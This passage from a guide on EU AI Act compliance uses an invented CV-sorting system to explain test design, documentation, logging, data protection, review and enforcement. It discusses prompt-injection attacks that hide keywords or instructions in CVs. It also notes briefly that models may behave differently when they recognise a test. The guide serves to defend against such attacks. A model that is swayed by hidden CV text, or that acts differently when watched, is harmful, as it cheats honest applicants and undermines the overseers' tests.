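Real-world tests can also take place in a regulatory sandbox, under the authority's supervision. Participation is voluntary. If the provider follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, Article 57 protects it from fines under the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that can't be reduced.

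Some sandboxes offer only legal and procedural advice, so they will not improve the evidence. Buscemi and colleagues use the term "digital sandbox" for those that also include structured technical testing, and a provider should ask which kind its authority runs. They also want a tamper-evident log and want each party to see only what its role requires. For example, the provider should not be able to read the authority's internal deliberations.

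At the end of a regulatory sandbox, the authority writes an exit report, which notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take into account favourably. The report does not replace the conformity assessment. It is useful for the test battery mainly because someone with no stake in a pass has questioned the choice of tests.

### Whether a battery is still worth running

Passing a battery might show only that the sorter can pass it, because attackers adapt, cases leak, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A sceptic could conclude that batteries are worthless as evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* supports part of this view, arguing that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Testers can at most try hard to break the defence and fail.

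That is a reason not to claim too much from a passed battery. If hidden lists of skills get a CV into the top ten in none of 149 independent attempts, the firm has good reason to believe that this trick, in this form, works less than 2% of the time. Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs was of this simple kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial audits to look for others.

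Some evidence also suggests that doing better on a good battery carries over to real use. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving its own long-running agents, and reported that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the agents were in use. It published no figures to support this, and its tests came from real failures, unlike those in a battery copied from a public benchmark.

Article 9 requires the provider to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so a test that puts a limit on a known risk is directly relevant. But adaptive attackers are now also a foreseeable risk, and a provider that ran only a fixed battery has not tested for them.

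## Writing and keeping the test record

The CV-sorter firm must put its test results in the technical documentation, the file that shows how a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 11 requires the firm to complete this file before it releases the sorter and to keep it up to date. An authority must be able to assess the sorter from the file, so raw test output alone is not enough. For a medical device or another product in Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer writes a single file that covers both the AI Act and the law for that type of product.

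### What Annex IV asks for

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the file. The table lists the points most important for testing, based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Point | What the file must contain | Example for the CV sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended purpose, and how this version relates to earlier ones | Version 2.4.1 ranks applications for shop jobs; it replaces 2.4.0 and has a new parser |
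| 2(a) | Pre-trained systems and tools from other companies, and how the provider used them | The purchased language model and the PDF parser |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data and its main characteristics, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, test logs and test reports | The test plan, a description of the 400 CVs, the log and the signed reports |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | The hidden-text check and the markers around each CV |
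| 3 | Limits on performance, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | A few CVs with hidden skills still reach the shortlist |
| 4 | Why the metrics suit the system | The firm counts entries into the top ten because only those cost a rival an interview |
| 5 | The risk management system | The risk entries and the reasons for each pass mark |
| 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | The change of parser |
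| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | EN 18286, and the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 |

Point 2(g) requires "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This is more naturally read as requiring every report to be in the file, dated and signed, than as covering only the reports that somebody signed. Under the second reading, a provider could leave reports of failures unsigned and so decide which results an authority sees.

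Article 2(8) offers a better argument for leaving some reports out, because it excludes testing before release from the Act. The exclusion cannot apply to the tests that Article 9(8) requires, since those must take place before release. But it does suggest that a developer who tries a new filter on ten CVs need not write a signed report. A workable rule is to write a report on every test run judged against a pass mark, whatever the result, and to record experiments only in the test log. If an experiment reveals a serious weakness, the firm now knows about that risk and must deal with it under Article 9.

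### Procedures that apply to every test

Article 17 requires the firm to have written procedures for testing (including how often it tests), data retention and record-keeping. It also requires an accountability framework, a natural place to name the "responsible persons", since the Act does not say who they are. I would have two people sign each report, a tester for the facts and a manager for the decision.

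These procedures cover all the firm's AI systems, so they belong in the documentation of its quality management system. The sorter's test results go in its own file. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, makes the same separation. The draft requires test plans to include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, and to state the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test. Documents need identifying details such as a title, date, author or reference number. The function that first approved a document, or another function with the relevant background information, must approve any change to it. The published standard may differ on these points, so the firm should check its wording.

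Clause 12 of prEN 18282, the CEN draft on cybersecurity, is about documentation. Its headings cover the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, "technical measures and testing", and instructions for use. The firm wrote its test plan in almost the same order, so it can reuse the plan's structure for the record. Measures and testing share a heading, which suggests that a test entry should name the defence it tests. The clause is four pages long at most, so it probably does not include a detailed template.

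### A specimen entry

An entry for the hidden-keyword test could look like this. The dates and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Test 7, hidden keywords; Articles 9(8) and 15(5) |
| Claim | Skills hidden in a CV put the applicant on the shortlist in fewer than 2% of attempts. |
| Threat | An applicant without access to the sorter copies skills from the advertisement into the CV where a recruiter cannot see them. A better-qualified applicant loses an interview. |
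| System version | CV sorter 2.4.1, with the model, parser, prompt and settings on version sheet 2.4.1 |
| Defences tested | The hidden-text check and the markers around the CV |
| Cases | 400 different invented CVs that the developers had not seen. Each ranked outside the top ten in five clean runs. We doctored each one once and entered it once against 99 unaltered rivals. There are 50 CVs for each of eight hiding places. |
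| Scorer | Rule 1.3: the attack succeeds if the doctored CV ranks in the top ten. A tester checked 20 verdicts by hand and found no errors. |
| Pass mark | One-sided 95% upper bound below 2%, so at most three successes in 400. The managing director set it on 3 May 2027, before the first run. |
| Result | 14 June 2027: three successes in 400 (0.75%), upper bound 1.9%. The successes are cases 31, 212 and 388, each from a different hiding place. |
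| Clustering | No CV appears twice, so we treated the attempts as independent. We considered using 40 CVs in ten variants each. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants, the design effect would have been 1.9, and the same result would have had an upper bound of about 2.7% and failed. The 400 CVs may still resemble one another, and a design effect of 1.09 would be enough to put the bound above 2%. |
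| Decision | Pass for hidden keywords. Test 8 covers hidden instructions. |
| Residual risk | We expect about 100 CVs with hidden text a year. At the upper bound, about two would reach the shortlist, and recruiters may not notice them. This test does not cover applicants who revise their text after each attempt; see test 11. |
| Signatures | Head of testing, for the facts, 16 June 2027; managing director, for the decision, 18 June 2027 |

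The entry makes clear that the sorter only just passed. A reader needs the number of different CVs to distinguish this pass from the clustered test that would have failed. An assessor can also see from the design effect of 1.09 how little clustering would reverse the decision.

The hiding places matter for a similar reason. If all three successful attacks had used the same hiding place, the success rate for that place would be three in 50, with an upper bound of about 15%, and the firm would have to test it separately and in full.

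The figures should match the tested level of cybersecurity given in the instructions for use, which must also include known circumstances that could affect that level. For this test, the provider could write that hidden keywords succeeded in three of 400 attempts, and that recruiters should still check that the skills the system found in shortlisted CVs are visible on the page.

### Test logs and operating logs

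The harness writes the test log, which records what the testers ran and the results. While the supermarket chain uses the sorter, the sorter writes the operating log. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. For the sorter, useful events to log include each ranking with its time and version, each CV that the hidden-text check stopped, and each occasion when a recruiter overrode the shortlist.

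Article 12(3) sets minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification. The casino system would have to record the start and end of each use, the ban list it searched, the face images that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Test logs and operating logs have different retention periods. Test logs are part of the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires the provider to keep for ten years after placing the system on the market. The same period applies to the quality system's documentation and the declaration of conformity. Article 19 requires the provider to keep operating logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the provider's control, so the firm may have none to keep if the chain runs the sorter on its own computers.

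Article 18 counts ten years from when the provider places the system on the market, so on a literal reading the firm could discard the file after that even if recruiters still use the sorter. The draft of EN 18286 from CEN-CENELEC requires documents to remain available for at least the system's lifetime. The firm should keep each version's record for ten years after that version's release or until the last customer stops using it, whichever is later.

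The sorter's operating log also records the test CVs as ordinary applications, because the firm sends them through the normal interface. A month later, someone monitoring the system could mistake 400 doctored CVs for widespread cheating by applicants. The firm should keep a list of test cases outside the sorter, use it to exclude them from usage figures, and copy the matching operating-log entries into the test log before those entries expire.

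CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18229-1, covers how providers should decide which events to record in operating logs. Its headings include "continual reassessment" of that choice, hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and the four items that Article 12(3) requires for remote biometric identification. The sections on storage, retention, log protection and privacy all start on the same page, so providers will probably have to work out the details themselves.

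The draft also requires anyone who follows it to comply with parts of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. A provider will therefore need both. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

### Version numbers and tamper-evident storage

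A test result applies to one version of the system, so the record must show exactly which one. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to be able to link each version to its instructions, technical documentation and test evidence, and to every business that received it. It also recommends linking the version to specific models and datasets. The sorter's own version number is not enough, because the model supplier could replace the model while the number stays the same. The firm can keep a version sheet that lists everything the harness has to hold fixed, and issue a new version number whenever an item changes.

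The firm should also track versions of the test record. If a tester finds a mistake in a signed report, the firm should add a dated correction and keep the original.

The Act does not prescribe tamper-evident storage, although the draft of EN 18286 asks for protection against loss of integrity. A simple method is to link the log entries through their fingerprints:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous one, and *H* is a standard fingerprint function such as SHA-256. If someone later changes case 212 from a success to a failure, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later fingerprint.

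Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the entire chain. The firm should therefore give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, when the managing director sets the pass mark and again at the end of each run. The first timestamp is good evidence that the pass mark existed before the test, as Article 9(8) requires.

The chain proves only that nobody changed the entries afterwards. It cannot reveal a false entry or a failed run that the firm never logged. The harness can make missing runs visible by numbering each run before it starts. The model supplier's invoices provide a second check. A full test needs about 40,000 calls, so an assessor who sees 80,000 calls on the invoice and one run in the log should ask about the other 40,000.

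### Personal data in test cases

Keeping test logs for ten years can conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it. The GDPR still applies under Article 2(7) of the AI Act. A firm could argue that Article 18 of the AI Act requires it to keep the logs, and that the GDPR does not require it to erase data it must keep by law.

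That argument is weaker than it looks, because Annex IV requires information about the test data and its main characteristics, not the data itself. Annex IV also requires the test logs. The firm chose to have its harness write the full text of every CV into the log, but a log with only case numbers, ranks and verdicts would still be a test log.

The firm can avoid most of the problem by using invented CVs for every test that decides a pass or a failure, and it can then keep those cases in full for the whole period. If it also replays real applications, it should store their text separately, with an earlier deletion date, and keep only case numbers and results in the permanent log. Nobody will be able to rescore those cases after the deletion, and the firm should state this in the report.

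The fingerprint chain has to allow for such deletions. If the chain includes the text of a CV, nobody can check that part of the chain once the text is deleted. The firm should instead put a fingerprint of the text into the chain. It should add a random code to the text before calculating the fingerprint and delete the code together with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short item, such as a phone number, and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.

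### Deleting the data behind a bias test

The firm may need to know applicants' ethnic origin or health conditions to test whether the sorter disadvantages people on those grounds. The GDPR treats this information as special-category data and restricts its use. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias by sex or age is easier.

Article 4a, which the amending law added, allows providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The provider must pseudonymise the data, limit access to it, keep it from other parties, and record why it was necessary. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)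 says that providers should already be able to rely on this permission while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

After the deletion, nobody can repeat the test on the same data. An update to the sorter six months later might bring the bias back, and the firm could not compare the two versions on the same people. Article 4a does not allow the firm to keep the data for that comparison.

The firm can reasonably argue that it has not corrected a bias until a new test shows the repair worked, and keep the data until then. If the first test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so only the retention period limits storage. The firm therefore needs to set that period before it collects any data.

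The permanent record can still contain the number of people in each group, the share who reached the shortlist, the confidence bounds, the test code, how the firm chose the sample, and the date of deletion. The firm should merge very small groups, because a figure for two people may reveal who they are.

To test later versions, the firm can write pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the detail that caused the bias, such as a name or a gap for medical treatment. An assessor may ask why the firm needed real data at all if invented CVs work, so the firm should record the reason during the first test. It needed real data to find an unknown bias, while the pairs only check whether a known one has returned.

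On a plain reading, the rule against sharing also prevents the supermarket chain from using this permission to pass its employees' health data to the firm. The amended law gives deployers a similar permission, so the chain could instead run the harness on its own computers and send the firm only the totals.

### Keeping attack cases secret

The test record needs enough detail for an authority to judge the tests, but an applicant could use the same detail to game the system. The held-out cases must also stay hidden from the developers. Article 21(3) requires authorities to keep the documentation they receive confidential, which removes one reason for the firm to omit details. The larger risk is disclosure through the firm's own staff and publications.

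Annex VIII requires the firm to enter its electronic instructions for use in the EU database of high-risk systems, most of which is open to the public. The instructions should therefore give the kind of attack and its success rate, but not the wording of successful attacks or where they were hidden. The report in the technical documentation can describe the method and give one example of each technique. The firm can keep the complete cases in an encrypted annex with its own access list, and include the annex's cryptographic hash in the report.

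The firm can keep the test logs in a separate annex, which is still part of the file if the firm can produce it on request. This satisfies Annex IV even on a strict reading that requires the file to contain the logs. The draft of EN 18286 also allows technical documentation to refer to evidence that the provider keeps elsewhere. At least two people should hold the key to the annex, since the firm may have to open it nine years later.

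The firm can keep the details of an attack secret, but it should still disclose the weakness to the people who have to guard against it. For example, if attacks using hidden comments still work on the sorter, the chain needs to know to remove comments from CVs.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, provide the elements of Annex IV in a simplified manner. The amending law extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise but face similar burdens. A company that chooses this option must use a form from the Commission, and notified bodies must accept the form.

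As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued the form. Its web page on the amended provision, *Article 11*, still says that the Commission "shall establish" one, and the Act sets no deadline. A reposted list of the Commission's planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, mentions simplified quality management for smaller firms but no documentation form.

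Until the form exists, a small firm has to meet Annex IV in the ordinary way. The form will probably not save much testing work, because Article 11 lets a small firm present the Annex IV elements in a simplified way but still requires all of them. Article 17 also allows a firm's quality management system to be proportionate to its size. If the CV-sorter firm is small, it can write one-page entries like the specimen now and copy them into the form later.

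### Software that drafts the requirements

A small firm without a lawyer may also struggle to work out which requirements its test record has to meet. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open-source tool for this task. The tool uses a database of the amended Act. A language model extracted individual duties and permissions from it, and a second model checked them.

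The tool reads a system's documentation, but not its code, and proposes facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts. A conventional program then determines the system's risk level, and the language model writes the requirements and cites the provisions behind each one.

The researchers tried the tool on two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical scans. The tool produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all based on Articles 9 to 15. A majority rated all 37 as correct and complete, 35 as clear and 36 as specific to the system.

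These results are less impressive than they look because the experts gave almost everything 4 or 5 out of 5. A language model that rated the same sample always agreed with the majority on correctness and completeness, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same. The experts were not lawyers, and nobody checked whether the tool had missed any requirements. The study supports the claim that the requirements follow the provisions they cite, but Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim that a firm that meets those requirements will comply with the Act.

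The comments reveal some faults to look for. The tool sometimes turned an optional provision, such as real-world testing, into a requirement. The two requirements that the experts found unclear were 297 and 353 words long, and one expert recommended splitting such texts into verifiable parts. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV tool named program files that no expert had opened.

The CV-sorter firm could use the tool to draft the list of requirements in its file, then check each requirement against the Act and split it into parts that can each be checked with a single test. The facts the tool fails to find may be just as useful, because an assessor who starts from the same documents will not find them either. For the CV-ranking system, the tool read three files and left 38 of 44 facts blank, though some of those facts may not have mattered for that system.

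## How the record is reviewed, and by whom

The CV-sorter firm must check its own completed file before release, while a notified body must check the file for the casino system. After release, public authorities can ask either provider for its records.

### The provider's own three checks

Annex VI describes internal control in a few lines. It requires three checks but does not specify who should make them. Spain's AI supervisory agency supplies some of the detail in a guide written for its sandbox pilot (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not binding. It predates the 2026 amendments, but those did not change Annex VI.

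| Check | What the reviewer does for the sorter | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| The quality management system complies with Article 17 | Compare the firm's procedures with the article's 13 elements, then follow one test through to see whether staff obeyed them | The quality manager |
| The technical documentation shows that the system meets Articles 8 to 15 | Read the test entries, question the calculations and rerun some cases | Someone who understands statistics and did not run or sign the tests |
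| The design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation | Compare the version sheet with the software about to go on sale, and the monitoring plan with the data the firm can really collect | An engineer who knows the sorter |

The second check takes the most work. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists seven requirements that an assessment has to cover, from risk management in Article 9 to cybersecurity in Article 15. AESIA recommends that the provider first confirm that the file covers every requirement, then assess the system against each one. Reading is enough for some requirements, but others need trials or tests. The provider must also document the review and have that record ready for the market surveillance authority.

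For the third check, AESIA wants staff with suitable qualifications and knowledge of the system, who are often the people who built it. Annex VI does not prohibit testers from reviewing their own reports, so the firm needs its own rule against it, at least for the second check. A firm with a dozen employees may have nobody suitable and could hire a statistician for a few days.

According to AESIA, the provider has passed the assessment once it has carried out all three checks, though this can only be true if the checks found nothing wrong. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which Annex V requires it to issue under its "sole responsibility".

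### A review of the hidden-keyword entry

Suppose that in July 2027 an analyst from another product team at the firm reviews Test 7, the specimen entry for hidden keywords. The entry records three successes in 400 attempts and an upper bound of 1.9%, just below the 2% pass mark.

She first checks the claim that the attempts were independent because, according to the entry, a design effect of 1.09 would reverse the result. In the case store, she finds that a language model wrote the 400 CVs by rewording 80 career histories five times each. The names, employers and layouts differ, but the five versions of each history describe the same experience and get almost the same rank when clean. Two of the three successes, cases 212 and 388, come from the same history.

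With five CVs per history, the design effect is 1 + 4*ρ*, so it reaches 1.09 at a correlation of only about 0.02. The analyst can estimate the correlation from pairs of CVs that share a history:

*ρ* = (*P*₂ − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is the overall success rate, 0.0075, and *P*₂ is the share of pairs in which both CVs succeeded. Each history gives ten pairs, so there are 800 pairs in all. Both CVs succeeded in one of them, so *P*₂ is 0.00125 and *ρ* is about 0.16. The design effect is then 1.64, which reduces the effective sample from 400 to 244 and raises the upper bound to about 2.5%.

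The estimate depends on one pair of successes and would have been close to zero if they had come from different histories, so the analyst looks in the log for other signs of clustering. The other three CVs with that history all ranked 11th, one place short of success, while most of the CVs that missed the shortlist ranked 13th or lower. That makes a real correlation more likely. The firm also has to show that the bound is below 2%, so any remaining doubt counts against the pass.

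Next she checks when the managing director set the pass mark. The entry is dated 3 May 2027, and the outside timestamp confirms it. However, the log also contains a trial run of 20 CVs on 28 April, and a manager who had seen the result could have chosen a limit to fit it. None of the 20 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The trial was too small to show whether the sorter would meet a 2% limit, so she accepts the date and notes the trial.

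Finally, she checks the results. She applies the scoring rule to all 400 saved rankings and gets the same three successes. She then picks 40 cases at random, so that the testers cannot choose them, and runs them again on version 2.4.1. All 40 verdicts match the log, which is good evidence that the log is genuine.

Her review note could read:

> Test 7 does not meet its pass mark. The 400 CVs come from only 80 career histories, and allowing for this, the upper bound is about 2.5%. I found no fault in the date of the pass mark or the recorded verdicts. Under the test plan, the team must repair the sorter and repeat the full test with 400 separate histories. The original report stays on file with this note.

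The plan requires a repair after any failure, so that a bad system does not get a second chance to pass by luck. The testers may object that they built the test badly and should be allowed to repeat it without changing the sorter. They could fairly argue that the sorter has not been shown to be unsafe, but the plan still requires the repair.

### Examination by a notified body

The provider of the casino system sends its file and its quality management system documentation to a notified body. It must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and take the first approval.

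Under point 4.3 of Annex VII, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the notified body examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires it, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. For the casino system, that data could include the volunteers' photographs and the recordings from the door, so the provider should ask volunteers to consent to this access.

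Point 4.4 lets the body demand more evidence or more tests. If the body is still not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Even if none of the 60 disguised volunteers got past the camera, the body could ask for tests with another 60 or test the camera with its own disguises. The provider should leave time for further tests in its release schedule and keep the test site available.

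Point 4.5 gives the body access to the model itself, including its parameters, if the body makes a reasoned request, needs the access to assess conformity, and has exhausted all other reasonable means. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. A provider that bought its face-recognition model may not have the parameters, so its agreement with the supplier should cover such a request.

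#### The decision and the certificate

If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

AESIA adds that a notified body may turn an application away at the outset if it can see that the product will fail. AESIA also says that a provider that has been refused can appeal, but cannot submit the same application again without changing the system or the documentation.

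A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product, and the notified body can renew it for up to the same period after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets.

Between renewals, the body also carries out periodic audits, may visit the premises where staff design and test the system, and may run additional tests. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must take place. Makers of medical devices undergo annual audits and unannounced visits, according to AESIA, and a casino provider could reasonably prepare for something similar.

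### What authorities can demand after release

Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. An authority does not need to suspect a fault first. The Act defines testing data as data used to independently evaluate the system before release. The 400 doctored CVs fit that definition, so the firm should expect to open its encrypted annex of attack cases if an authority asks.

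Source code has stronger protection under Article 74(13). The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15;
- it has exhausted the tests, audits and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

A thorough test record therefore helps to protect the code from disclosure. If an authority can rescore all 400 rankings and repeat the attacks, it will find it harder to argue that it needs the code to answer its questions.

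An authority may also need information about the purchased language model. If it has made every appropriate effort to get this information and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant.

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. The firm could hardly write 400 new CVs, repair the sorter and repeat the test in that time, so it should keep an unused set of cases ready. The firm could receive an order even if its record is sound, because Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

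#### Requests from fundamental-rights bodies

Suppose several applicants over fifty complain to a national equality body that the sorter never shortlists them. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, the body requests the firm's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must provide it and, where necessary, get it from the firm. Before the amendments, the body could request the documentation itself and only had to inform the authority.

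If the documents do not show whether the sorter discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise tests, and the authority must involve the equality body closely in them. The firm may then face a test that it did not design and that defines success differently, so its own report should explain clearly why it chose its metric.

#### Inspections by the AI Office

The AI Office supervises the sorter instead if the same company developed both the sorter and the model. Article 75a lets the Office seek information through a simple request or a formal decision. The company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A formal decision obliges it to answer.

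The Office can also inspect business premises, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as necessary for the inspection. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. Outside an inspection, the Office can order the company to give access to the AI system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

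The Office can order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order could conflict with the duty to delete the health or ethnicity data used in a bias test. Article 75a does not settle which duty prevails, so the company should raise the conflict with the Office before the deletion date.

A company under investigation may offer commitments, such as repeating a test with independent cases. The Office can make these binding and close the investigation, but can reopen it if the company breaks them or gave incomplete information.

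### Fines and confidentiality

Member states set the detailed rules on fines within the ceilings in Article 99. For large companies, the ceiling is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, it is the lower of the two.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Ceiling for a small firm with €4 million turnover | Ceiling for a large company with €2 billion turnover |
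|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to meet a provider's duties | €15 million | 3% | €120,000 | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million | 1% | €40,000 | €20 million |

If an authority asks for all reports on hidden-text tests and the firm sends only those for tests the system passed, the reply is incomplete and the firm risks a fine, even if every figure is correct. The rule applies only to replies, so it does not cover a misleading report that nobody asks for, although such a report may breach the firm's duties on technical documentation.

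When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the firm acted deliberately or negligently, how far it cooperated, and whether the firm itself reported the problem. The analyst's note on Test 7 could help the firm if the firm acted on it, but would be very damaging if the firm released the sorter unchanged.

Model suppliers can also be fined. The amending law extended the higher ceiling to breaches of the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to cooperate with the provider. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties on companies it supervises to make them answer a formal information request or submit to an inspection. These penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover per day.

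Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to keep confidential any trade secrets and source code the provider hands over. The fundamental-rights bodies that receive documents have the same duty. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. If a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

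Authorities may exchange information and issue warnings, and the AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty. AESIA's assurance that providers have no reason to fear disclosure is therefore slightly too strong. The firm should mark the wording of successful attacks as confidential before it sends the file, so that officials know which details would help an attacker.

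### Whether providers should judge their own tests

The analyst who rejected Test 7 works for the company that wants to sell the sorter. A less careful colleague might have accepted the phrase "400 different invented CVs" without opening the case store, and probably nobody outside the company would have noticed. Critics of internal control worry about this kind of lapse.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, are concerned that Annex VI requires only a single assessment by the provider, whereas a notified body continues to audit a provider after issuing the certificate. They argue that one examination proves little for a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can fully inspect. In their view, how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour matters more, and an assessor can judge that only over time. All four work for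 Germany's accreditation body, which assesses assessors' competence, but they write in their own name.

Other product laws partly support the critics. A toy maker may assess its own product only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, according to AESIA's overview, and lifts always need a notified body. The CV-sorter firm may assess its own system even though most of the standards do not exist yet. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the EU's machinery rules require outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. But most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in classes where other devices do.

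Toys are also an imperfect comparison, because laboratories have agreed methods for testing them. An outside assessor of the CV sorter would have no agreed method for measuring resistance to hidden text, and might accept the firm's own method.

The practical objection to outside assessment is that there are too few assessors and they take too long. AESIA reports that approval of a medical device in Spain used to take about 6 to 12 months on average, and now takes up to 18 months under the newer EU rules. Spain has only one notified body for those devices. If the sorter needed an outside assessment and the firm applied in January 2027, an 18-month wait would last until July 2028, seven months after its duties begin. A CV sorter may take less time to assess than a medical device, since it needs no clinical evidence. But there are hardly any notified bodies for AI yet, and adding every hiring,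 credit and education system to their workload would lengthen the wait for biometric providers, who have no alternative.

Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and allows fines against those that breach their obligations, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

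The early pilots offer little evidence either way. AESIA's guide contains instructions for assessments but no results. Buscemi and colleagues do not report whether the start-up in the EUSAIR pilot would have found its weaknesses without outside testers. The most useful evidence would come from an authority having independent reviewers repeat the check on a random sample of files that firms have passed, then comparing the results.

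The Commission will need such evidence if it wants to change the rules. Article 43(6) lets it extend outside assessment to hiring and other Annex III uses, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Their limited capacity is a good reason not to make that change in 2027, but it does not resolve the critics' objection, and that reason will weaken as more bodies are designated.

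The firm can pay an outsider to review only its most important test entries. A statistician reviewed Test 7 in perhaps three days, using the case store and the log, and overturned the result. The supermarket chain could reasonably ask for such a review before it buys the sorter.

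## When the tests must be run again

Suppose the CV-sorter firm repaired the version that failed its review and repeated the hidden-keyword test with 400 separate career histories. The sorter passed, with three successful attacks, and the firm released it as version 2.5.0 in January 2028. If the model supplier later replaces the language model, that result describes a sorter no longer in use. A result can also lose value while the system stays the same, for instance when someone publishes a new attack. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after certain changes to the system, so the firm needs its own rules for when to repeat tests in other cases.

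### Substantial modifications

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the modified system (European Commission, *Article 43*). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

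It is unclear what "affect" means here. If it covered only changes that break compliance, a provider would have to test the changed system to find out whether it needed assessing. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Read literally, that could include almost every update. Schnurr (2026) warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this reading would discourage providers from improving their systems, and wants routine updates left out. The paper belongs to the same industry-supported series as Schnurr's work on suppliers, but the concern is reasonable. A workable rule for the firm is to treat a change as substantial if it could plausibly turn a pass into a failure.

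Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, which says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. In a new assessment, the firm can therefore reuse its earlier results for those aspects, with a written reason for each.

Under Annex VII, the provider of the casino system must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

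A customer that makes a substantial modification also becomes the provider of the modified system. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a CV-screening system for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to evaluate its own employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. The retailer would probably have to carry out the new assessment itself. The CV-sorter firm can keep some customers from becoming providers by accident if it states in its instructions which settings they may change and tests the sorter at the limits of those settings. For example, if the chain may lengthen the shortlist from ten to thirty, the firm also needs doctored CVs whose original versions rank just below thirtieth place.

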